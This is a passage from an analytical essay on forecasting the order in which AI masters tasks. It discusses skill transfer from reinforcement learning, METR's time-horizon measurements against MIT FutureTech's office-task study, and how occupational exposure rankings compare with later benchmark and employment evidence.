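Some of the transfer in such studies is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain points just by learning to format its answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples and then tested it on MATH500. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after practice. The paper reports that the original score was low largely because the model did not put its answers in the expected form, so only the ten-point gain from practice is good evidence of transfer.

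Format probably also explains some of the losses. After Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on math, its average on logic puzzles rose from 9% to 24%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67% to 61%. Its score rose from 70% to 82% on one programming test and fell from 65% to 39% on the other. A model that had simply become worse at programming would be unlikely to improve so much on the first test.

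Transfer can also come from subjects that the model barely learned. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on one category of puzzle at a time. Practice on algorithms raised its algebra score from 24% to 53%. Practice on games raised the algebra score to 46%, although the model made little progress at the games themselves. That gain can't have come mainly from skill at games, so the model may have learned something more general, such as working carefully before answering.

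### Chat practice and mathematics

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of these experiments in *Where and What to Reward?*, because they separated the subject of the practice from the kind of reward. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, some of them math problems and others ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a reward model, a second AI system trained on human preferences that scores a whole response without seeing the correct answer.

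| Practice | Reward | Math (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training a model on chat with no answer key improved its mathematics and programming almost as much as training it on math with an answer checker. The math-trained model did modestly better on a set of very hard contest problems (14.3% to 11.7%) and on a second programming test (61.1% to 56.4%), but it was far behind the chat-trained model in conversation. Better formatting explains little of the improvement. Badly presented answers accounted for only 1.8 percentage points of the starting model's error rate on MATH500, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

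The conversation scores come from another language model that compares pairs of responses, so they measure which responses AI judges favor. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the chat-trained model's score fell to 21.9 and the math-trained model's to 8.9, but their order stayed the same. The result still fits poorly with the verifiability claim, because training with a rough, learned judge improved a skill that no program can check, and improved it more than training with an exact checker did. Similarly, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was remarkably good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning.

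These experiments may show less about learning than they appear to. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise the programming score from 58.5% to 83.5%, and 5,000 did no better. A thousand chat prompts are too few to teach programming, so the model must have acquired the skill in pretraining, and the practice got it to use that skill. This kind of transfer is broad and takes little training, but it is limited to skills the model already has. Patel and Sutskever worry mainly about skills the model does not have yet, and no public experiment has tested transfer of those in a leading model.

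### Transfer between agents' tasks

Transfer is less consistent when a model has to act in an environment than when it answers questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained in a single environment often improved in others too, but training in BabyAI, a simple simulated world, lowered their score on an online shopping task from 28.59 to 10.25. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training improved agents in the environment where they trained but often made them worse elsewhere.

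Skills seem to transfer better between similar tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model separately in six social and negotiating environments and tested each version in all six. Skills carried over best between environments with a similar structure, and often in only one direction. Math may be an unusually good subject to start from. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated minimum accuracies that its models are mathematically guaranteed to reach. Training on math raised these guarantees in every other subject tested, but training on database queries lowered the guarantee for math by 4 points.

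The best result for agents comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained a model to predict how a computer will respond to an action. Training on command-line terminals alone raised its score on terminals from 32.8 to 47.0, on software projects from 52.0 to 63.5, on web search from 20.2 to 32.0 and on calls to outside tools from 53.5 to 58.5. Gains in three areas that the model had not trained on at this stage are hard to reconcile with the view that every skill has to be trained separately. But this model was predicting a computer's responses, while the agents that got worse at online shopping had to decide what to do.

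### Observations that would separate the explanations

To decide among the three explanations, we need tasks for which they make different predictions. Mathematics and programming don't help, because all three predict that AI would master both subjects early.

| Observation | If frequency in text sets the order | If checkability sets the order | If spending sets the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same programming problems in a common and a rare language | The rare language lags | Both improve together, since the tests are the same | The rare language lags if few customers use it |
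| A good checker appears for one of two similar tasks | Neither task changes | Only that task jumps | Only that task jumps, and only for companies that buy practice in it |
| A private test of a common chore that nobody trains for and no program can mark | It improves as models read more text | It stays nearly flat | It stays nearly flat |

Comparing programming languages is the easiest test to run, but it cannot separate the effect of a language's frequency in the training data from the effect of spending, because companies also have more reason to pay for training in popular languages. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a language and controlling how much of it a model reads, as they did when comparing entities. Tracking when new checkers appear is more promising. If models suddenly improve at a computer task a few months after a reliable checker for it appears, but not at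 a similar task without one, the improvement can be attributed to checkability.

The private test bears most directly on generalization. It could use Toner's problem of planning a child's summer, if parents rather than a program scored the plans and nobody published the questions. Steady improvement would mean skills were carrying over from the subjects that companies do train. A flat score would support Patel's view, unless the models were already near the maximum score.

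Only a developer could run the cleanest experiment, because outsiders can't be sure what a company has left out of its training. The developer would train two copies of a large model identically, except that one would get no practice in a field such as law, and then compare them on legal work. If the copy without legal practice did nearly as well, paying lawyers for demonstrations would have added little to what the model learned from mathematics and programming.

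## Whether AI masters short tasks before long ones

How often a task appears in text, whether its answers can be checked and how much is spent on it all depend on the task's subject. A simpler proposal is that AI masters tasks in order of length, meaning how long they take a skilled person. In OSWorld 2.0, agents failed more often at the desk jobs that took people longer, which roughly fits this proposal. If the rule held generally, a forecaster could estimate when AI would master a task by timing people at it.

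### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known evidence for the rule. Until November 2026 it used 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

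METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Each model then attempts every task, usually six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(minutes)

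Here p is the chance of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much each doubling of length lowers the log-odds. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half. At that length the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% success the left side is 1.39. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 2.3 halvings (1.39 ÷ 0.6) shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

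### Growth, and the end of the scale

GPT-4 (March 2023) has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 34 times as long, or a doubling every 5.7 months. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12 hours. That would mean a doubling every two and a half months since GPT-5, though two models are too few to establish a pace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

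The rate at which time horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had consistently hired fast or slow workers, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that scales every horizon equally does not change the doubling time.

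By early 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models. Its *February 2026 progress report* described the set as "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so few are hard enough to show where a stronger model begins to fail. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line program on its own in *MirrorCode*, a test from Epoch AI. Epoch AI presented this as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

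*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. They designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither failure is obviously due to the length of the task.

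### Errors that compound

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed that the early results arose because agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single action. Even a small chance of error at each step would then add up over a long job, as it does in long multiplication. The table gives the chance of getting every step right if errors are independent.

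| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. Making a tenth as many errors therefore lets it finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, whatever the subject. If steps were proportional to working time, models would master tasks in nearly the order of their length, and would go quite suddenly from almost always failing tasks of a given length to almost always finishing them. In real work, mistakes matter less because an agent can notice and fix them.

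Repeated attempts at the same task show whether random slips are the cause. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at one task would all end the same way only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

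A different reading of the table fits these results better. Perhaps one step in a hundred is one the model can never do. The table then gives the share of tasks the model can do, rather than its chance of success on each attempt. It would finish the same 37% of hundred-step tasks every time and always fail the rest. The model would still master longer tasks later on average, but retrying would not help, and the order among tasks of equal length would depend on which ones contained an impossible step. Presumably both readings are partly right, since GPT-5's results did vary on a third of the tasks.

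Task length also predicts difficulty unevenly within METR's own set. Nguyen and Fithian fit a curve instead of assuming a straight-line relationship, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Outside that range, length predicts difficulty well. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to AI success.

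### Office work at one hour and at ten

Task length mattered far less in a larger study of ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) drew tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. They had GPT-4 screen 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 on which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 turned these into written assignments of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

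People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the assignment would take a person. A score of 7 or more out of 9 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, the raters accepted 60% of the answers and thought 27% were better than an average worker's.

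The fitted curve is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

where p is the chance that a rater accepts the answer. Time has to be in minutes for the curve to match the data. The median assignment took 2.75 hours, and with 165 minutes in the formula p is 60%, the same as the overall acceptance rate. With 2.75 hours in the formula it would be 71%. A one-hour task then has a log-odds of 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.78, or 0.54, which is a 63% chance of acceptance. For a ten-hour task the chance is 57%. Around the average rate, ten times the length costs about 6.6 percentage points.

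Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope in METR's data and got −1.08, compared with −0.27 in their own data. The table shows three different rules, all starting from 63% at one hour.

| Length of task | MIT FutureTech's curve | Slope from METR's data | Independent steps, in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% | 1% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% | Practically 0% |

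If the −1.08, like the −0.27, comes from pooling models of different strength, the curve for any single model is probably steeper and the disagreement larger.

Models from 2025 had almost the same slope as models from 2023 and 2024 (−0.28 and −0.27), so the newer ones gained about equally at every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models improved by 8 to 10 points a year on tasks from five minutes to 24 hours long. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which models suddenly become able to do all the tasks of a certain length. At that rate, raters would accept 88% to 97% of answers on most of these tasks by 2030, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

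A time horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. The fitted 50% horizon is about 100 hours, and the fitted 80% horizon is under three seconds, which is far outside the data. Doubling times also mislead, because a flatter curve needs a smaller gain in success rate to double the horizon. The feasible task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's four. But on MIT FutureTech's curve, a model doubles its 50% horizon by going from 50% to 52% on tasks of the original length, whereas on the slope from METR's data it has to reach 58%. Mertens and colleagues make the same point and prefer to measure progress by success rates.

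### Differences between job families

The slope depends on the kind of work. It was indistinguishable from zero in 11 of the 22 job families in the study, which are O*NET's groupings of occupations.

| Job family | Answers accepted | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
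| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Some of these differences are noise. With only 600 ratings, the legal slope could be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.46, so longer legal tasks may be harder for AI after all. The healthcare slope is based on more than 5,000 ratings and probably differs from the computing slope.

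Repair work has the highest acceptance rate because the study covers only the text-based parts of the job, so the figure doesn't show that AI can repair an engine. The acceptance rate is 19 points higher for repair work than for legal work, almost the difference the curve predicts between one task and another a thousand times as long. In this study, knowing a task's field would help a forecaster more than knowing its length.

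### Why the two studies disagree

Software alone can't explain a slope of −1.08, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT FutureTech study was only −0.29, close to the average for all work. Code tends to fail completely if one part is wrong, while a memo with a weak paragraph may still be usable, so software may explain some of the difference. But the form of the tasks probably matters more.

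METR's longer tasks include debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another problem. An MIT FutureTech assignment supplies everything needed in about 150 words and can be answered in about a page. A person might spend ten hours on one because they have to read, think and redraft. A model would write about as much for it as for a one-hour assignment, and may need few steps that depend on earlier ones.

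Mertens and colleagues offer a formula for this, although their results don't rely on it. Suppose the number of steps that must all go right grows as the task's duration to the power γ. The slope is then −γ ÷ σ, where σ measures the variation in how many steps a model can manage before a fatal mistake. If σ is the same in both studies, γ is a quarter as large for the office assignments, because their slope is a quarter as steep (0.27 against 1.08). If a software task ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps, an office assignment ten times as long would have only 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as many. But nobody has counted the steps, and a larger σ for the office assignments would also flatten their curve.

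Screening also helps to flatten the decline in AI's success rate as tasks get longer. GPT-4 removed tasks that it rated as unlikely to benefit much from a language model, and GPT-5 then removed or rewrote tasks that needed anything other than text. Long projects are especially likely to involve opening files, consulting colleagues or returning to the work a week later, so the screening probably removed more of the long tasks that AI would fail than of the short ones.

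The grading also differs. METR's programs check whether the result works, while MIT FutureTech's raters judged whether a manager would accept it. If raters sometimes guess, the curve becomes flatter. For example, if true success fell from 80% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, but half the verdicts were coin tosses, the measured rates would be 65% and 45%, half the true drop. Raters may also miss errors that only show up when someone uses the work, and a ten-hour task has more room for those. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings is unlikely to have biased their estimates much, but they did not test the answers by using them.

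They did test for errors in the estimated durations, which also flatten a curve. To turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, the raters' estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which seems too much even for people guessing how long a hypothetical assignment would take. Very short tasks don't explain the difference either. METR's set includes some that take seconds, but its slope was still −0.99 without the shortest ones.

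How long a task AI can complete when the task is clean and checkable is a poor guide to how long a task it can complete in real work, even within software. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of the task length models can handle with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gap is too large to come from extrapolation alone.

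### What carries over from short tasks to long ones

If METR's steeper curve is right for a kind of work, skill at short tasks carries over to long ones only gradually. A model that can write one function reliably still has to become more dependable, or fill in its last few missing skills, before it can build a whole system. Progress on any part of the work then extends the horizon. A forecaster can order the tasks by length with some confidence, but difficulty varies so widely at each length that AI was rebuilding programs that take people weeks while it still failed some jobs that take them an hour.

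The flat curve could mean that models generalize well over length, so that one able to write a good short report can also write a good long one. It could also mean that the long assignments were not long for a model, in which case the study did not test generalization over length. The 700-word limit makes the second explanation hard to rule out. Researchers could test this by giving models the same ten-hour assignments with real files to work through and a full-length report to deliver, and checking whether acceptance still fell by only six or seven points.

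In the MIT FutureTech study, models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by the most on short tasks and by less on long ones, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. Size alone therefore seems to help less with long tasks than the other changes developers made between 2023 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models need extra training, perhaps reinforcement learning, to learn how to combine short pieces of work into long ones. If so, staying on course through a long task is partly a separate skill that developers have to train for, and the order in which AI masters long tasks will depend on the areas in which they train it.

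## Predictions from studies of occupational exposure

Occupations mix short tasks with long ones, and easily checked work with work that nobody checks. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have ranked occupations by how much of their work a computer could do or speed up, which researchers now call exposure. Exposure does not estimate job losses, but it implies that AI should master tasks in the most exposed occupations first. The older rankings long predate ChatGPT, so forecasters can check them against what happened.

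### Routine work first

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, sought to explain how computers had changed American jobs since 1960. A computer follows stored instructions, so it can take over a task only if a programmer can write down what to do in every case. The paper calls such tasks routine. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check are not routine, because people do these things without being able to state the rules.

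| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller work: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing: computers help people |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace people | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

The theory fitted the data they had. They placed the average American job in 1960 at the 50th percentile for each kind of task. By 1998 the average job had risen to the 62nd percentile for tasks such as persuading and managing, and fallen to the 44th for routine mental work. The shift was small in the 1960s and strongest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

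The right-hand column has been a poor forecast for machines that learn from examples. AI now grades retinal photographs, passes a simulated bar exam and drives taxis, and only cleaning still looks safe. Autor and colleagues did specify that the need for explicit instructions held "at present", and they noted in a footnote that neural networks had so far played little part.

### Three bottlenecks

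By 2013, machine learning had improved enough that Frey and Osborne, in *The Future of Employment*, no longer required a task to follow explicit rules before counting it as automatable. They argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task not held back by one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

They turned this into a ranking in two steps. First, they and a group of machine-learning researchers used descriptions in the O\*NET database to label 70 occupations they felt sure about, giving a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of an occupation's tasks and a 0 if not. Then they described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings related to the bottlenecks, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels and used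 that pattern to give each occupation a probability of computerization.

Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 made up 47% of American employment, a figure that newspapers repeated for years. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a "rough timeline". Most workers in transport, offices and factories would be replaced in a first wave, perhaps within a decade or two. Progress would then slow until engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks.

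All 702 probabilities depend on the 70 judgments. Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labels and predicting the other half, and it scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that their labels were consistent, but not that they were correct. In a few cases the model's probabilities contradicted their labels. They had marked waiters as not automatable, but the model gave waiters 0.94. It gave maids and housekeepers, whom they had also marked as not automatable, 0.69. They thought the model might be correcting their mistakes, but so far their label for housekeeping has been the better forecast.

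The ranking also gave little weight to the first bottleneck. Frey and Osborne wrote that robots' trouble with perception and handling objects would probably not go away within a decade or two, which was a good prediction. Yet their high-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity on average than the low-risk ones (36 against 22) and much less originality (32 against 51). The creative and social ratings seem to have mostly determined the ranking, and manual jobs ended up near the top, including roofers at 0.90.

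The paper also anticipated programs that would learn from large collections of code to write software to a person's specification, but its ranking put software application developers at 0.042, among the safest workers in the economy. Its best prediction was about driving. It gave taxi drivers 0.89, and driverless taxis are now in paid use, though only in some cities.

### Scoring abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, used a method that they had developed before ChatGPT. It starts from ten areas of AI progress, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, and 52 human abilities listed in O\*NET, such as oral expression and arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents judged how closely each area was related to each ability. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, A, and an occupation's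 score is a weighted average over its abilities:

score = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Suppose a job used only two abilities, oral expression and arm-hand steadiness. Oral expression has an exposure of 8 and a combined weight of 3, while arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 2 and a combined weight of 1. The job's score would be (24 + 2) ÷ 4, or 6.5.

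Felten and colleagues adapted the index to language models by setting the weights of the nine areas other than language modeling to zero. Telemarketers ranked as the most exposed occupation, and 14 of the next 19 occupations were college teachers of subjects such as history and law. Legal services became the most exposed industry.

The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Because the index hardly changes when nine of its ten technologies are removed, it gives forecasters little information about which technology matters. It probably mainly separates desk jobs from physical ones. None of the ten technologies involves a robot, so manual jobs were unlikely to score high from the start. The original version already had financial examiners, actuaries, judges and mathematicians in its top ten, so the move toward professional work began before chatbots.

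### Scoring tasks one at a time

The best-known recent ranking comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality, and sorted tasks into three categories:

- E0: no exposure. The model would save little time or make the result worse.
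- E1: direct exposure. A chatbot alone would halve the time.
- E2: exposure through software. A chatbot alone would not, but someone could build a tool on top of a language model that would.

An occupation then gets three scores, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks in those categories:

α = E1  β = E1 + 0.5 × E2  ζ = E1 + E2

For interpreters and translators, the human raters' scores were 76.5% for α and 82.4% for β. An occupation with 17 equally weighted tasks, of which 13 are E1, two are E2 and two are E0, would have the same scores, because α would be 13/17 and β would be (13 + 0.5 × 2)/17. The upper bound, ζ, would be 15/17, or 88.2%.

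Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 apply the categories to O\*NET's tasks. Using β, they estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. Exposure rose with wages. It averaged 6% in jobs that need almost no preparation and 47% in jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree.

### How the order turned over

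The table lists Frey and Osborne's probabilities next to β from Eloundou and colleagues' human raters. The first five rows are the occupations with the highest β. The last three are examples of jobs that need little preparation, and the β shown for each is the average for all such jobs.

| Occupation | Chance of computerization (2013) | Exposure, β (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 0.23 | 84% |
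| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 83% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 82% |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | 81% |
| Animal scientists | 0.06 | 78% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | about 6% |
| Food preparation workers | 0.87 | about 6% |
| Floor sanders | 0.87 | about 6% |

One column gives the chance that computers can do a whole job, and the other gives the share of tasks that AI speeds up. Despite this difference, the order is nearly reversed. Creative and professional work moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and manual work did the opposite.

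Clerical work with text and numbers stayed near the top of the rankings. Frey and Osborne gave tax preparers a 0.99 probability of automation in 2013, and the human raters of 2023 thought that language models with suitable software could speed up all of their tasks. Telemarketers were the most automatable of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations and the most exposed in Felten and colleagues' ranking. Rule-following programs, machine learning and chatbots all seem suited to this kind of work, so its high ranking does little to show which theory of AI was right.

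Writers are a more informative case. Frey and Osborne thought a computer could produce something new without much difficulty, but that people would struggle to state what they value in a poem or a joke clearly enough to program it. They had dropped a similar requirement for explicit rules when they considered other kinds of work. They made the same assumption about conversation, which they thought would require someone to supply computers with common sense that people find hard to put into words. Language models learned much of this taste and common sense from examples, which is good evidence that a machine can acquire a skill people can't specify.

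It is weaker evidence that the new ranking is a good forecast. By March 2023, when the first versions of both language-model studies appeared, it was already clear that ChatGPT wrote well, so a ranking with writers near the top largely described what AI could already do. Developments since then are a fairer test, and the results are mixed. Eloundou and colleagues found the highest exposure in occupations that rely on programming, which has held up very well. They also found lower exposure in occupations that rely on science and critical thinking, which looks doubtful after the mathematical results of 2026.

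Ratings for mathematicians depended heavily on the rater. Frey and Osborne gave them a 0.047 probability of computerisation, citing O\*NET's statement that they develop new principles "to advance mathematical science". Ten years later, GPT-4 labeled all of the occupation's tasks as directly exposed. That greatly overstated the abilities of 2023 chatbots, which still failed at long multiplication, but as a forecast for 2026 it was more accurate than nearly everyone else's.

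### Tests on real work

Exposure scores are estimates, and since 2025 researchers have been testing AI directly on work tasks. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each producing something for a client or manager. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model in the original 2025 study matched or beat the expert in just under half of comparisons, roughly three times the rate of the previous year's models. They also note that the graders often disagreed with one another. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons.

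The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, reported a much lower success rate than GDPval in the same season. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. Reviewers judged whether a client would accept the AI's version, and in October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, compared with a success rate close to 50% on GDPval. Both figures are too old to show what AI can do now. Still, they differ widely for work that an exposure study would tend to rate highly, since people do nearly all of it at a computer. GDPval's tasks are smaller and come with most of what is needed to do them, whereas a freelance project often calls for several kinds of software and a full set of working files.

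*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on the kind of judgment that Frey and Osborne had expected to remain human work. Its benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. In one, the model must advise a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote a brilliant division chief who doesn't fit the collaborative culture. Another language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution, and human graders checked a sample of the results.

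| Model | Average share of checklist met | Answers meeting the whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The two columns are consistent if a typical checklist has five or six items and models miss items more or less at random, since 0.884 to the power 5.7 is about 0.496. On that reading, the models can handle every kind of point but tend to leave something out. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all the leading models. OpenAI's models gained about 23 percentage points in two years, and they also improved on questions without numbers.

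These results are evidence against the social bottleneck, at least for written cases. But a manager also has to get the division chief to accept the decision, and a business-school case can't test that. Frey and Osborne gave chief executives a 0.015 probability of computerisation mainly because their work involves this kind of negotiation, along with meetings.

All three tests use computer work, so they can't show whether manual jobs belong at the bottom of the exposure ranking. Their occupations also come from the exposed end, where exposure may not predict success well. For example, Felten and colleagues ranked legal services as the most exposed industry, but legal work had the lowest acceptance rate of any job family in the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected.

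### Who uses AI, and for what

Usage records show which tasks people choose to bring to AI. In early 2025, Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* sorted millions of conversations with Claude by O\*NET task. About 37% concerned computing and mathematical work, although those occupations employ only about 3% of American workers. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) similarly analyzed 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot. They most closely matched the work of interpreters and translators, the occupation that Eloundou and colleagues' human raters had ranked first for direct exposure.

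This agreement gives the newer rankings some support, but it is not independent proof, because a company's conversations reflect its customers, and Claude has long been popular with programmers. People also ask chatbots for help with tasks that chatbots do badly. A conversation about a contract doesn't show that the advice was sound or that anyone acted on it.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than the exposure figures might suggest. According to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses now use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The newer rankings would put those industries near the front, so the pattern across industries supports the rankings even though overall adoption is low. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew survey from late 2025 in which 21% of workers did at least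 some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Eloundou and colleagues had estimated that 80% of workers were in occupations where a language model could speed up at least a tenth of the tasks.

Call centers are the best test of the employment predictions, because studies with quite different theories agreed that telephone sales would be among the first jobs to disappear. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Employment fell by less than 2% a year, although the rankings treated the business as almost completely exposed. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centers found other jobs in customer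 service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

The Philippines handles calls for much of the English-speaking world, and its contact-center and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, as reported by The Straits Times. Frey and Osborne had warned that companies may put off buying labor-saving machines where labor is cheap, and that their estimates left out wages. Telemarketing was the job they rated most likely to be automated, and the thirteen years since then show that a high probability of automation reveals little about when it will happen.

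### What exposure can and cannot show about generalization

These rankings are less useful for forecasting how AI's skills carry over from one task to another than their precision suggests. One reason is that they record opinions. Eloundou and colleagues say that their raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations. The raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed for 80.8% of tasks, but random labels would match almost as often. The raters called about 15% of tasks directly exposed and GPT-4 called about 14%, so labels assigned at random at those rates would match 75% of the time. The raters and GPT-4 disagreed on 19.2% of tasks, so they both applied the label to (15 + 14 − 19.2) ÷ 2, or about 5%, of tasks. That is only about a third of the tasks the raters called directly exposed.

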